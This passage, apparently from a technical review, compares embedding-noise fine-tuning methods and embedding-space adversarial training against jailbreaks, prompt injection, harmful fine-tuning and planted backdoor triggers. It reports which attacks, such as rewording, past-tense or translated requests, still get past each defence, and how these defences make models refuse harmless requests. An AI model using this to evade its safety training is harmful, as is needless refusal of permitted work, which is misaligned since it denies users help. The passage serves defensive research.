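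The gain over NEFTune may not come from the symmetry, because the symmetric method trains on two copies and NEFTune trains on only one. Yadav also tried a single copy with plus-or-minus noise. It won 61.32% of comparisons on Alpaca, compared with 64.92% for the pair, which suggests that a second copy helps. Yadav does not report a test of two copies with independent noise, which would have shown whether the copies need to be opposites.

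SymNoise also lengthened answers further, from 1,404 characters to 1,700 on Evol-Instruct, so the doubts about length apply to it too. On the multiple-choice tests it scored within about a point of NEFTune, except for a gain of 1.9 on ARC with Llama 1. The paper appeared at a 2025 conference and online in May 2026, but it tests only OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, which date from 2022 and 2023.

### In-domain and out-of-domain scores side by side

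Nam and colleagues come closer to separating the two kinds of gain, because they score each tuned model separately on mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and helpfulness. When they tuned four models on school mathematics, noise helped little outside that subject. They also did ordinary instruction tuning on the same models, using about 3,000 general instructions from Dolly, a dataset written by people. None of the eleven tests closely resembles this training data. The table gives the average change in points compared with tuning without noise. Their method, LfU, perturbs the inner layers.

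| Method | Mathematics | Knowledge | Reasoning | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEFTune | +1.7 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| LfU | +4.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.9 |

NEFTune's gain in mathematics came mostly from two models, Mistral (+3.3) and Llama 3.1 (+2.0). Its gain in helpfulness came almost entirely from Mistral.

The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 scored 60.5 in mathematics before any further tuning. Tuning it on Dolly lowered the score to 56.6, an example of a model forgetting an old skill while it learns something else. With NEFTune the score was 57.7, so noise prevented about a quarter of the loss. With LfU it was 60.3.

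Nam and colleagues also tested whether NEFTune makes a model insensitive to the noise it was trained with. They added noise of the same strength to the embeddings of mathematics problems and measured how far the vectors in each layer moved. The vectors moved less in the LfU model than in the NEFTune model, although LfU adds no noise to embeddings in training. Training on noisy inputs is therefore not the most effective way to make a model smooth.

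They also tested safety by training Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests, using 5,000 examples, and then running five training steps on harmful answers. On the HEx-PHI set of harmful requests, those five steps raised the share that drew a harmful answer from 2.7% to 34.8% after ordinary refusal training, from 2.4% to 29.1% with NEFTune and from 2.4% to 5.8% with LfU. On another set, PureBad, the final shares were 55% after ordinary training, 37% with NEFTune and 10% with LfU. NEFTune's noise made the refusals a little more durable, but more than a quarter of the requests in both sets still drew harmful answers.

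*Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (2026) also uses NEFTune as a baseline on text from other domains. Like SWEP, its method learns the perturbations instead of sampling them from a fixed distribution. The learned perturbations matched or beat the alternatives on ROUGE-1 in most settings. Their advantage was clearest on out-of-domain datasets, though the paper calls these gains moderate.

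It also compares continuations of a text about a 7-bit character code, which is far from the tuning data. The baseline without perturbation drifted off the subject and broke down. The NEFTune model kept some of the subject but mixed Spanish, English and Czech. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a model can do better than the baseline on unfamiliar text and still produce something useless.

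### Medical exams and financial reports

The medical study by Christophe and colleagues avoids the problem of answer length by scoring proposed answers instead of letting the model write freely. They computed how probable the model found the full text of each answer and counted the question as correct if the right answer was the most probable. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and the larger Mixtral on medical questions and dialogues, with and without NEFTune. In some runs, they first continued pre-training on a 65-billion-token mixture that was mostly medical text. Each cell gives accuracy without noise, then with noise.

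| Model | MedQA | USMLE practice exams | Medical part of MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 54.3 → 60.7 | 62.6 → 62.0 | 68.3 → 70.4 | 58.1 → 58.6 |
| Mistral, more pre-training | 58.4 → 62.7 | 63.8 → 64.0 | 72.3 → 73.5 | 60.8 → 59.8 |
| Mixtral | 62.6 → 66.9 | 72.7 → 70.1 | 79.1 → 79.6 | 62.9 → 64.6 |
| Mixtral, more pre-training | 67.1 → 68.3 | 73.6 → 72.8 | 79.9 → 79.8 | 65.3 → 65.3 |

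The noise helped most on MedQA, raising scores by 4.1 points on average, but lowered scores on practice exams for the US medical licence by 1.0 point. The tuning data included questions from MedQA but not the practice exams, so the gain seems not to have transferred to unfamiliar material. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the results, though, because MedMCQA supplied nearly a quarter of the tuning data and gained only 0.3 points. MedQA is also similar to the practice exams, since it consists of licensing-exam questions.

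Noise helped less after more medical pre-training. The average gain over the four tests fell from 2.1 points to 1.1 for Mistral and from 1.0 to 0.1 for Mixtral. A model that has already learned more about the field may rely less on memorizing its tuning set.

In finance, *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* reports that noise raised F1 in entity recognition from 0.901 to 0.912. That is a difference of about six entities on the paper's small in-domain test set. The paper gives a noise magnitude of 0.1 without saying how it enters the formula. If 0.1 is NEFTune's α, the noise was fifty times weaker than the weakest that Jain and colleagues tried, and it probably had no effect. If it is the largest change to a coordinate, the noise was roughly ten times stronger than usual. The paper warns that its model may struggle with other kinds of text, such as informal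 social media posts.

### Noise in the hidden layers

NoiseFiT, the method in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, moves the noise from the embeddings to the hidden layers, with the aim of reducing false statements. The program runs the model on clean and on noisy input and computes a signal-to-noise ratio for each layer:

ratio = average size of the clean activations / average change that the noise causes

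It then adds noise to only a few layers, usually three. The researchers tried choosing the layers with the highest ratios and those with the lowest. The amount of noise also depends on how uncertain the model is, through a factor e^H, where *H* is the average entropy of its predictions. This factor is 1 for a model that is certain of every next token and 10 for one that always splits its probability evenly between ten tokens.

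The training objective combines the ordinary loss on the clean text, a penalty when the noisy prediction differs from the clean one, and a smaller penalty when the predictions from two noisy passes differ from each other. Each step therefore needs at least three forward passes, while NEFTune needs one.

The researchers generated 832 simple factual questions and answers with the model Grok 3, tuned five models on them, and tested the models on 208 similar questions. Grok 3 also graded the answers, and a higher score means fewer hallucinations. For each model, the table gives the average and best scores across the four three-layer noise settings reported.

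| Model | Untuned | Tuned without noise | Noise, average | Noise, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 33.2 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 48.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 50.6 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 60.0 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| Mistral (7B) | 70.6 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 78.4 |

The paper's discussion highlights the best settings, which the researchers could identify only from the test results. The averages are fairer and are still better with noise on every model, but by just 0.2 points on Mistral. The paper reports a significant difference between the scores of models tuned with noise and those of the base model, but tuning without noise also changes the scores, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

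Instruction tuning itself caused some of the losses that noise partly reversed. On questions about animals, the untuned Mistral scored 63.5, the version tuned without noise scored 34.1, and the best version tuned with noise scored 43.6.

Results were mixed on standard benchmarks, which are less similar to the 832 questions. Of the 20 noisy versions of Mistral, 17 beat noise-free tuning on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but only three did on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For Llama 1B and Qwen, every noisy version did worse on IFEval. The paper also presents a rise in Llama 1B's score on competition mathematics from 0.05% to 0.17% as a benefit of noise, but the 0.05% is another noisy model's score. The noise-free model scored 0.07%, and all three scores are practically zero. The experiments did not include NEFTune, so they cannot show whether choosing layers by signal-to-noise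 ratio works better than simply perturbing the embeddings.

### Damaging the instructions instead

Training on noisy wording should prepare a model for careless prompts more directly than adding noise to its embeddings. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned small and large versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on about 123,000 examples. They damaged the instructions in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples and left the rest of each example intact. They used six kinds of damage: removing words such as "the" and "of", shuffling words, deleting words, replacing words with ones BERT proposed, inserting words BERT proposed, and adding typing errors. They then applied the same six to the instructions in benchmark tests.

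The table gives accuracy when every test instruction is damaged. BBH is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | MMLU, untuned | MMLU, clean tuning | MMLU, damaged tuning | BBH, untuned | BBH, clean tuning | BBH, damaged tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 8B | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
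| Llama 70B | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Tuning on damaged instructions never lowered accuracy in the eight comparisons, but in seven of them it added at most 1.4 points. That is a small gain for a test that uses exactly the kinds of damage the model trained on. After Llama 70B was tuned on clean instructions, damaging the test instructions lowered its MMLU accuracy from 78.1% to 71.4%, and tuning on damaged instructions recovered only 1.4 of those 6.7 points. The one larger gain, for Qwen 7B on BBH, mostly made up for harm from clean instruction tuning, since the untuned model did better than either tuned one.

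The results on GSM8K are hard to use. Without tuning, Qwen 7B solved 79.9% of the problems with clean instructions, 12.5% when a quarter of the instructions were damaged and 42.7% when all of them were. Accuracy should not rise as more instructions are damaged. This pattern would appear if the clean problems in a mixed test earned no credit, so the cause is probably a scoring error.

Alajrami and colleagues also tuned Llama 8B on instructions whose words they had completely shuffled. This model scored 64.8% on MMLU and 58.0% on clean GSM8K, compared with 64.4% and 56.0% after tuning on the original instructions. The researchers suggest that heavy noise pushes the model towards the core meaning of a task. A simpler explanation is that the model can often infer the task without the instruction, because the input text stays readable during tuning and the tests give several worked examples before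 each question. Such tests can hardly measure how well a model understands an unfamiliar instruction.

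## Does embedding-space adversarial training protect large language models against new kinds of attack?

Embedding-space adversarial training only partly protects large language models against new kinds of attack. Models trained to refuse harmful requests under embedding perturbations also resist many attacks that use computed strings of tokens, even though they never saw such attacks in training. They are much weaker against reworded requests, and most of them also refuse harmless requests more often.

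Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help. An attack that gets a harmful answer anyway is called a jailbreak. Suffix attacks leave the request unchanged and append tokens that a program has computed, often from the model's gradients. Rewording attacks change the request itself, usually with another language model. Nobody can predict every attack, so a useful defence has to work on attacks outside its training data. Testing on such attacks is a form of out-of-distribution test in which the attacker causes the shift. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, usually as judged by a classifier.

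### Refusing under perturbation

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced the method called continuous adversarial training, or CAT. Each safety example contains a harmful request, a harmful answer and a safe answer, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." A search of ten gradient steps looks for the perturbation *δ* of the request's embeddings that makes the harmful answer most probable. The program then changes the weights to minimize

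−log p(safe | x + δ) + log p(harmful | x + δ) − log p(good | u)

Here *x* stands for the embeddings of the harmful request, and *u* is a harmless prompt with a good answer. The first term rewards refusing under perturbation, the second penalizes the harmful answer, and the third keeps the model useful. The second term can fall without limit, because the probability of the harmful answer can always move closer to zero. Xhonneux and colleagues saw that models stopped answering harmless requests when training pushed this term too low, so they limited how far it could fall.

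They limited each token's perturbation to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length, although their list of settings gives 30% for two of the models. As with BERT, perturbations of this size probably never reach another word's embedding, so any protection against attacks made of words would have to generalize from smaller changes than those attacks make.

A variant called CAPO needs no harmless prompts. It aims to raise the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one by a fixed factor, about 7 at the usual setting, relative to a copy of the model from before training. The loss penalizes overshooting this target as much as falling short of it, so training does little to push the model toward refusing everything.

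### How much cheaper it is

The earlier method R2D2 trains on suffix attacks made of real tokens. Computing one of these attacks takes 2,570 forward and backward passes, while the ten-step search in embedding space takes 20. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes as CAPO over a whole training run. Their figures imply that it needs about 700 times as many as CAT.

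In practice, CAT saves less computation than you would expect from the count of passes, because R2D2 reuses old attacks. According to *MixAT* (2025), R2D2 took 16 hours on eight GPUs and CAT took 6 hours 40 minutes on two of the same type, so CAT used about a tenth of the GPU time.

### The first results

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked each model on 40 harmful requests. Each cell in the table shows the figure before and after training. GCG is a suffix attack, and PAIR is a rewording attack. MT-Bench scores answer quality out of 10, and the last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

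| Model and method | GCG success | PAIR success | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 5.8 → 4.6 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 5.8 → 4.6 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 8.1 → 7.4 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 8.1 → 7.5 | 97.5 → 90 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | 6.7 → 5.8 | 100 → 100 |
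| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 87.5 → 10 | 7.3 → 5.5 | 100 → 99 |

Every model became much more resistant to the suffix attack, which none of them had trained on. Resistance to rewording ranged from complete (Phi-3 with CAPO) to none (Phi-3 with CAT).

The perturbations were necessary for this. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but no perturbation, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. When they used one large gradient step instead of ten small ones, it fell by 62.5 points, though accuracy on knowledge tests dropped slightly more than with ten steps. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 matches a sample of only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

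An attacker who can alter the embeddings without any size limit still broke every model. That attack requires access to the model's weights.

### Refusing too much

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Knowledge benchmarks can hide it, because they usually present questions without the chat format that marks a user's message. Xhonneux and colleagues gave the original Zephyr 5,700 exam questions in chat format, and it answered all of them. The version trained with CAT refused 217, and the version trained with R2D2 refused 308.

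Part of the cause is that the harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, so the trained models tended to refuse commands and answer polite questions. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one when asked politely. This tendency could also let politely worded harmful requests through. On such requests, Zephyr's attack success rate fell from 52.5% to 0% after CAT and Mistral's from 42.5% to 15%, but Gemma's rose from 5% to 10% after CAPO. These rates may be too low, because the researchers found several harmful answers that their classifier had marked as safe.

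Answers can also get worse without becoming refusals. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) reports that Mistral's AlpacaEval win rate against Text-Davinci-003, adjusted for answer length, fell from 91% to 16% after continuous adversarial training (CAT). The drop of about one point on MT-Bench suggests a much smaller loss, although the training settings also differed.

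### Why a larger radius might help

Fu and Wang tried to explain why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the input. They studied a linear transformer, a simplified model whose attention layer has no softmax. It receives *N* solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker changes the last *M* examples by up to ρ each, and training perturbs the embeddings of all the examples by up to ε. They prove that the trained model's error under attack is at most

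O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller.

The bound has a weakness that also affects smoothness arguments for BERT. If ε grows while the embedding matrix stays the same, the model's prediction shrinks to zero whatever the input. The first term vanishes and the constant remains, so the bound improves even as the model stops solving the task. The setting is also far from jailbreaks, because the attacker shifts numbers by a limited amount and does not add or replace words. In the experiments, ε was 0.05, so ε⁴ was about 0.000006, which matters only if σ_min is also tiny.

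The bound is smallest when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, therefore adds a penalty to the CAT loss, β · Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)², where σ̄ is the average singular value. They tested six models on 100 harmful requests with six attacks, four of them suffix attacks. The attack columns in the table show the average success rate across the six attacks, and the last three columns show the AlpacaEval win rate.

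| Model | Attacks, original | Attacks, CAT | Attacks, ER-CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
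| Gemma 2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

Compared with CAT, ER-CAT kept Vicuna and Mistral more useful and made Llama 2 and Qwen more robust, but it did worse on both measures for Llama 3.1. The penalty may not have caused the gains, because Fu and Wang also reduced the weight on the safety part of the loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT, and that alone should preserve more helpfulness. Changing β from 0.2 to 1.0 also had no consistent effect on Vicuna or Qwen. Running CAT with the lower weight would have separated the effect of the penalty from that of the weight.

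### Perturbing reworded requests

*MixAT* uses a much harsher test, counting a request as broken if any of seven types of attack succeeds, because an attacker can try them all. By this measure, CAT hardly protected larger models. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 after CAT, the suffix attack GCG succeeded on only 5% of 40 requests, but two rewording attacks succeeded on 62.5% and 72.5%. This is probably because a suffix attack leaves the original request in the prompt, where the model can still recognize it, while a rewording removes it.

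In about half of the training batches, the paper's method, also called MixAT, searches for the worst perturbation around a paraphrase of the request, written with one of 40 persuasion strategies. In the other half, it searches around the original request, as CAT does. The table also includes training on the paraphrases without perturbations. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests that test for over-refusal. Attacks broke the original models on 90% to 100% of harmful requests, and the models answered 98% to 99% of the XSTest requests.

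| Model | Broken by any attack: CAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT | XSTest answered: CAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 67.5 | 77.5 | 15.0 | 50.0 | 94.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.5 | 70.0 | 25.0 | 48.4 | 84.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 92.5 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 52.4 | 71.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.5 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 42.0 | 92.0 | 47.2 |

Neither embedding perturbations nor paraphrases worked well alone. Training on both in separate batches also did worse than perturbing the paraphrases, with attacks succeeding on 22.5% of requests for Zephyr and 37.5% for Llama 3. When the researchers computed all the training attacks in advance against the model before adversarial training, instead of updating them as the model changed, the share of requests on which attacks succeeded about doubled.

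MixAT made the models much less helpful. Three of the four MixAT models refused more than half of the harmless XSTest requests. Scores on knowledge tests barely changed, but on MT-Bench, scored here out of 100, Llama 3's score fell from 73.3 to 55.6 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's from 85.3 to 62.3.

MixAT trains on paraphrases, and several of the test attacks also paraphrase, so its results on those attacks only partly measure protection against new kinds of attack. The suffix attack is a better test, and against it MixAT did no better than CAT on Zephyr or the smaller Qwen. On Llama 3 it did worse, with the attack breaking 22.5% of requests, compared with 7.5% for CAT. Adding some suffix attacks to the training reduced the share of broken requests to between 5% and 15% on the three models tested, but training took about eight times as long. With 40 requests, a rate of 15% has a standard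 error of almost 6 points, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

### The distribution gap

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods already find nearly the worst perturbation around each training request, but train on too few requests. A model may therefore withstand a computed attack on a request and still answer that request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language.

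Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text rather than only writing from left to right. Given a harmful answer, it can therefore generate many prompts that might have led to it. The researchers generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best against the target model, and ran CAT on them. They set no limit on the perturbation's length and controlled its strength through the number of search steps.

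The tests covered 100 harmful behaviours and five attacks. The table separates the attack that uses prompts generated by a diffusion model from the other four. The last column gives the XSTest score. The original model's score is lower here than in *MixAT*, probably because the two studies scored answers differently.

| Llama 3 8B | Most successful of four attacks | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
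|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 13 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with suffix attacks | 4 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts without perturbations | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

The results support the idea that perturbations and varied prompts protect against different attacks. Training on the diffusion prompts alone protected the model against similar prompts but not against an attack that tries many random alterations of a request. CAT protected against the random alterations but not against the diffusion prompts. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, DAT reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded to 18%, compared with 93% for CAT, and lowered the XSTest score from 74.8 to 46.4.

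Almost all of DAT's lead comes from the one attack that resembles its training data. Against the other four, it did about as well as CAT and MixAT on Llama 3. The main comparison also leaves out past-tense and translated prompts, the two failures that motivate the paper. The comparison is therefore good evidence that broader training data protect a model against more prompts like those in the data, but weak evidence about kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

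The quality of the prompts mattered more than their number. Raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of the diffusion attack from 54% to 22%. But after training on the 16 worst of the 1,000 prompts, the attack still succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on the single best prompt.

### Giving hard examples more weight

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, change neither the prompts nor the perturbations. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average loss over a batch with

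τ · log( average of exp(Lᵢ / τ) )

*Lᵢ* is the loss on example *i*, and τ sets how much weight the hardest examples receive. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the second receives 88% of the weight when τ = 1 and 55% when τ = 10. WARDEN adjusts τ during training, either by learning it along with the model or by solving for it at every step.

Zhang and colleagues applied WARDEN to CAT, CAPO and MixAT and averaged the success rates of four types of attack on 40 harmful requests. WARDEN helped most where the original method had left the model weak. With CAPO on Mistral, the average success rate fell from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell only from 97.5% to 95%. On Zephyr, the success rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model refused more than half of the harmless requests. One version of CAT with WARDEN stopped every attack on Llama 3, but the share of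 harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%. Adding WARDEN to MixAT caused no extra refusals, but the gains amounted to only a few requests.

The four attacks did not include programs such as PAIR, which use a language model to rewrite the request. CAT is weakest against these programs. WARDEN only reweights examples already in the batch, so it cannot supply what Hu and colleagues find missing. Zhang and colleagues themselves caution that WARDEN does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

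### Attacks hidden in documents

In a prompt injection, the malicious instruction sits in material that the model processes for a user, such as a web page. *SecPO* (2026) tested embedding perturbations as a defense by inserting ten trainable vectors into each training example in place of the attacker's text. Across six configurations on Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% after the same training on a fixed set of attacks written in words. Searching in embedding space takes less compute than searching over words, but it brought no gain over ordinary text that already covered the kind of attack in the test.

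### Has anyone tried random noise?

None of the jailbreak comparisons above includes a model trained on random embedding noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations. Xhonneux and colleagues showed that training without perturbations fails, but they did not show that the direction of the perturbation matters. It probably does, because for a request of 20 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, the worst step changes the loss about 286 times as much as a typical random step of the same size.

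The closest tests concern other threats. *Vaccine* (2024) addresses harmful fine-tuning, in which a customer's training data contain harmful examples that undo a model's safety training. During safety training, it perturbs the hidden vectors at every layer in the direction that raises the loss. *Vaccine* compares these perturbations with Gaussian noise on Llama 2, then fine-tunes each model on film reviews mixed with harmful examples.

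| Perturbation in safety training | Harmful answers | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random, variance 0.001 | 56.4 | 93.8 |
| Random, variance 0.01 | 53.6 | 69.6 |
| Random, variance 0.1 | 37.2 | 56.4 |
| Gradient, size 1 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
| Gradient, size 5 | 46.2 | 92.8 |
| Gradient, size 10 | 44.2 | 89.0 |

After ordinary safety training, the model gave 55.2% harmful answers and had 94.4% accuracy. Random noise noticeably reduced harmful answers only when it left the model barely able to sort reviews, a task on which guessing scores about 50%. The gradient perturbation reduced harmful answers moderately with little loss of accuracy, and later defences still build on it, including the one in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026). In Nam and colleagues' experiments, adding NEFTune's random noise to embeddings during refusal training also gave only slight protection against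 harmful fine-tuning.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, compared three kinds of training on failures that the models had not trained against: adversarial perturbation of the embeddings, adversarial perturbation of an early hidden layer, and random noise of the same size added to that hidden layer. For text, they used Llama 2 and a DeBERTa classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, which they tested on misleading texts written by people. Adversarial perturbation of the hidden layer usually gave the best balance between ordinary and robust performance, but on the classifier it did not always beat random noise. The researchers had planted triggers in Llama 2, keywords that make it produce a fixed nonsense answer, and under some settings all three kinds of training strengthened its response to them.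 The researchers did not test jailbreaks.
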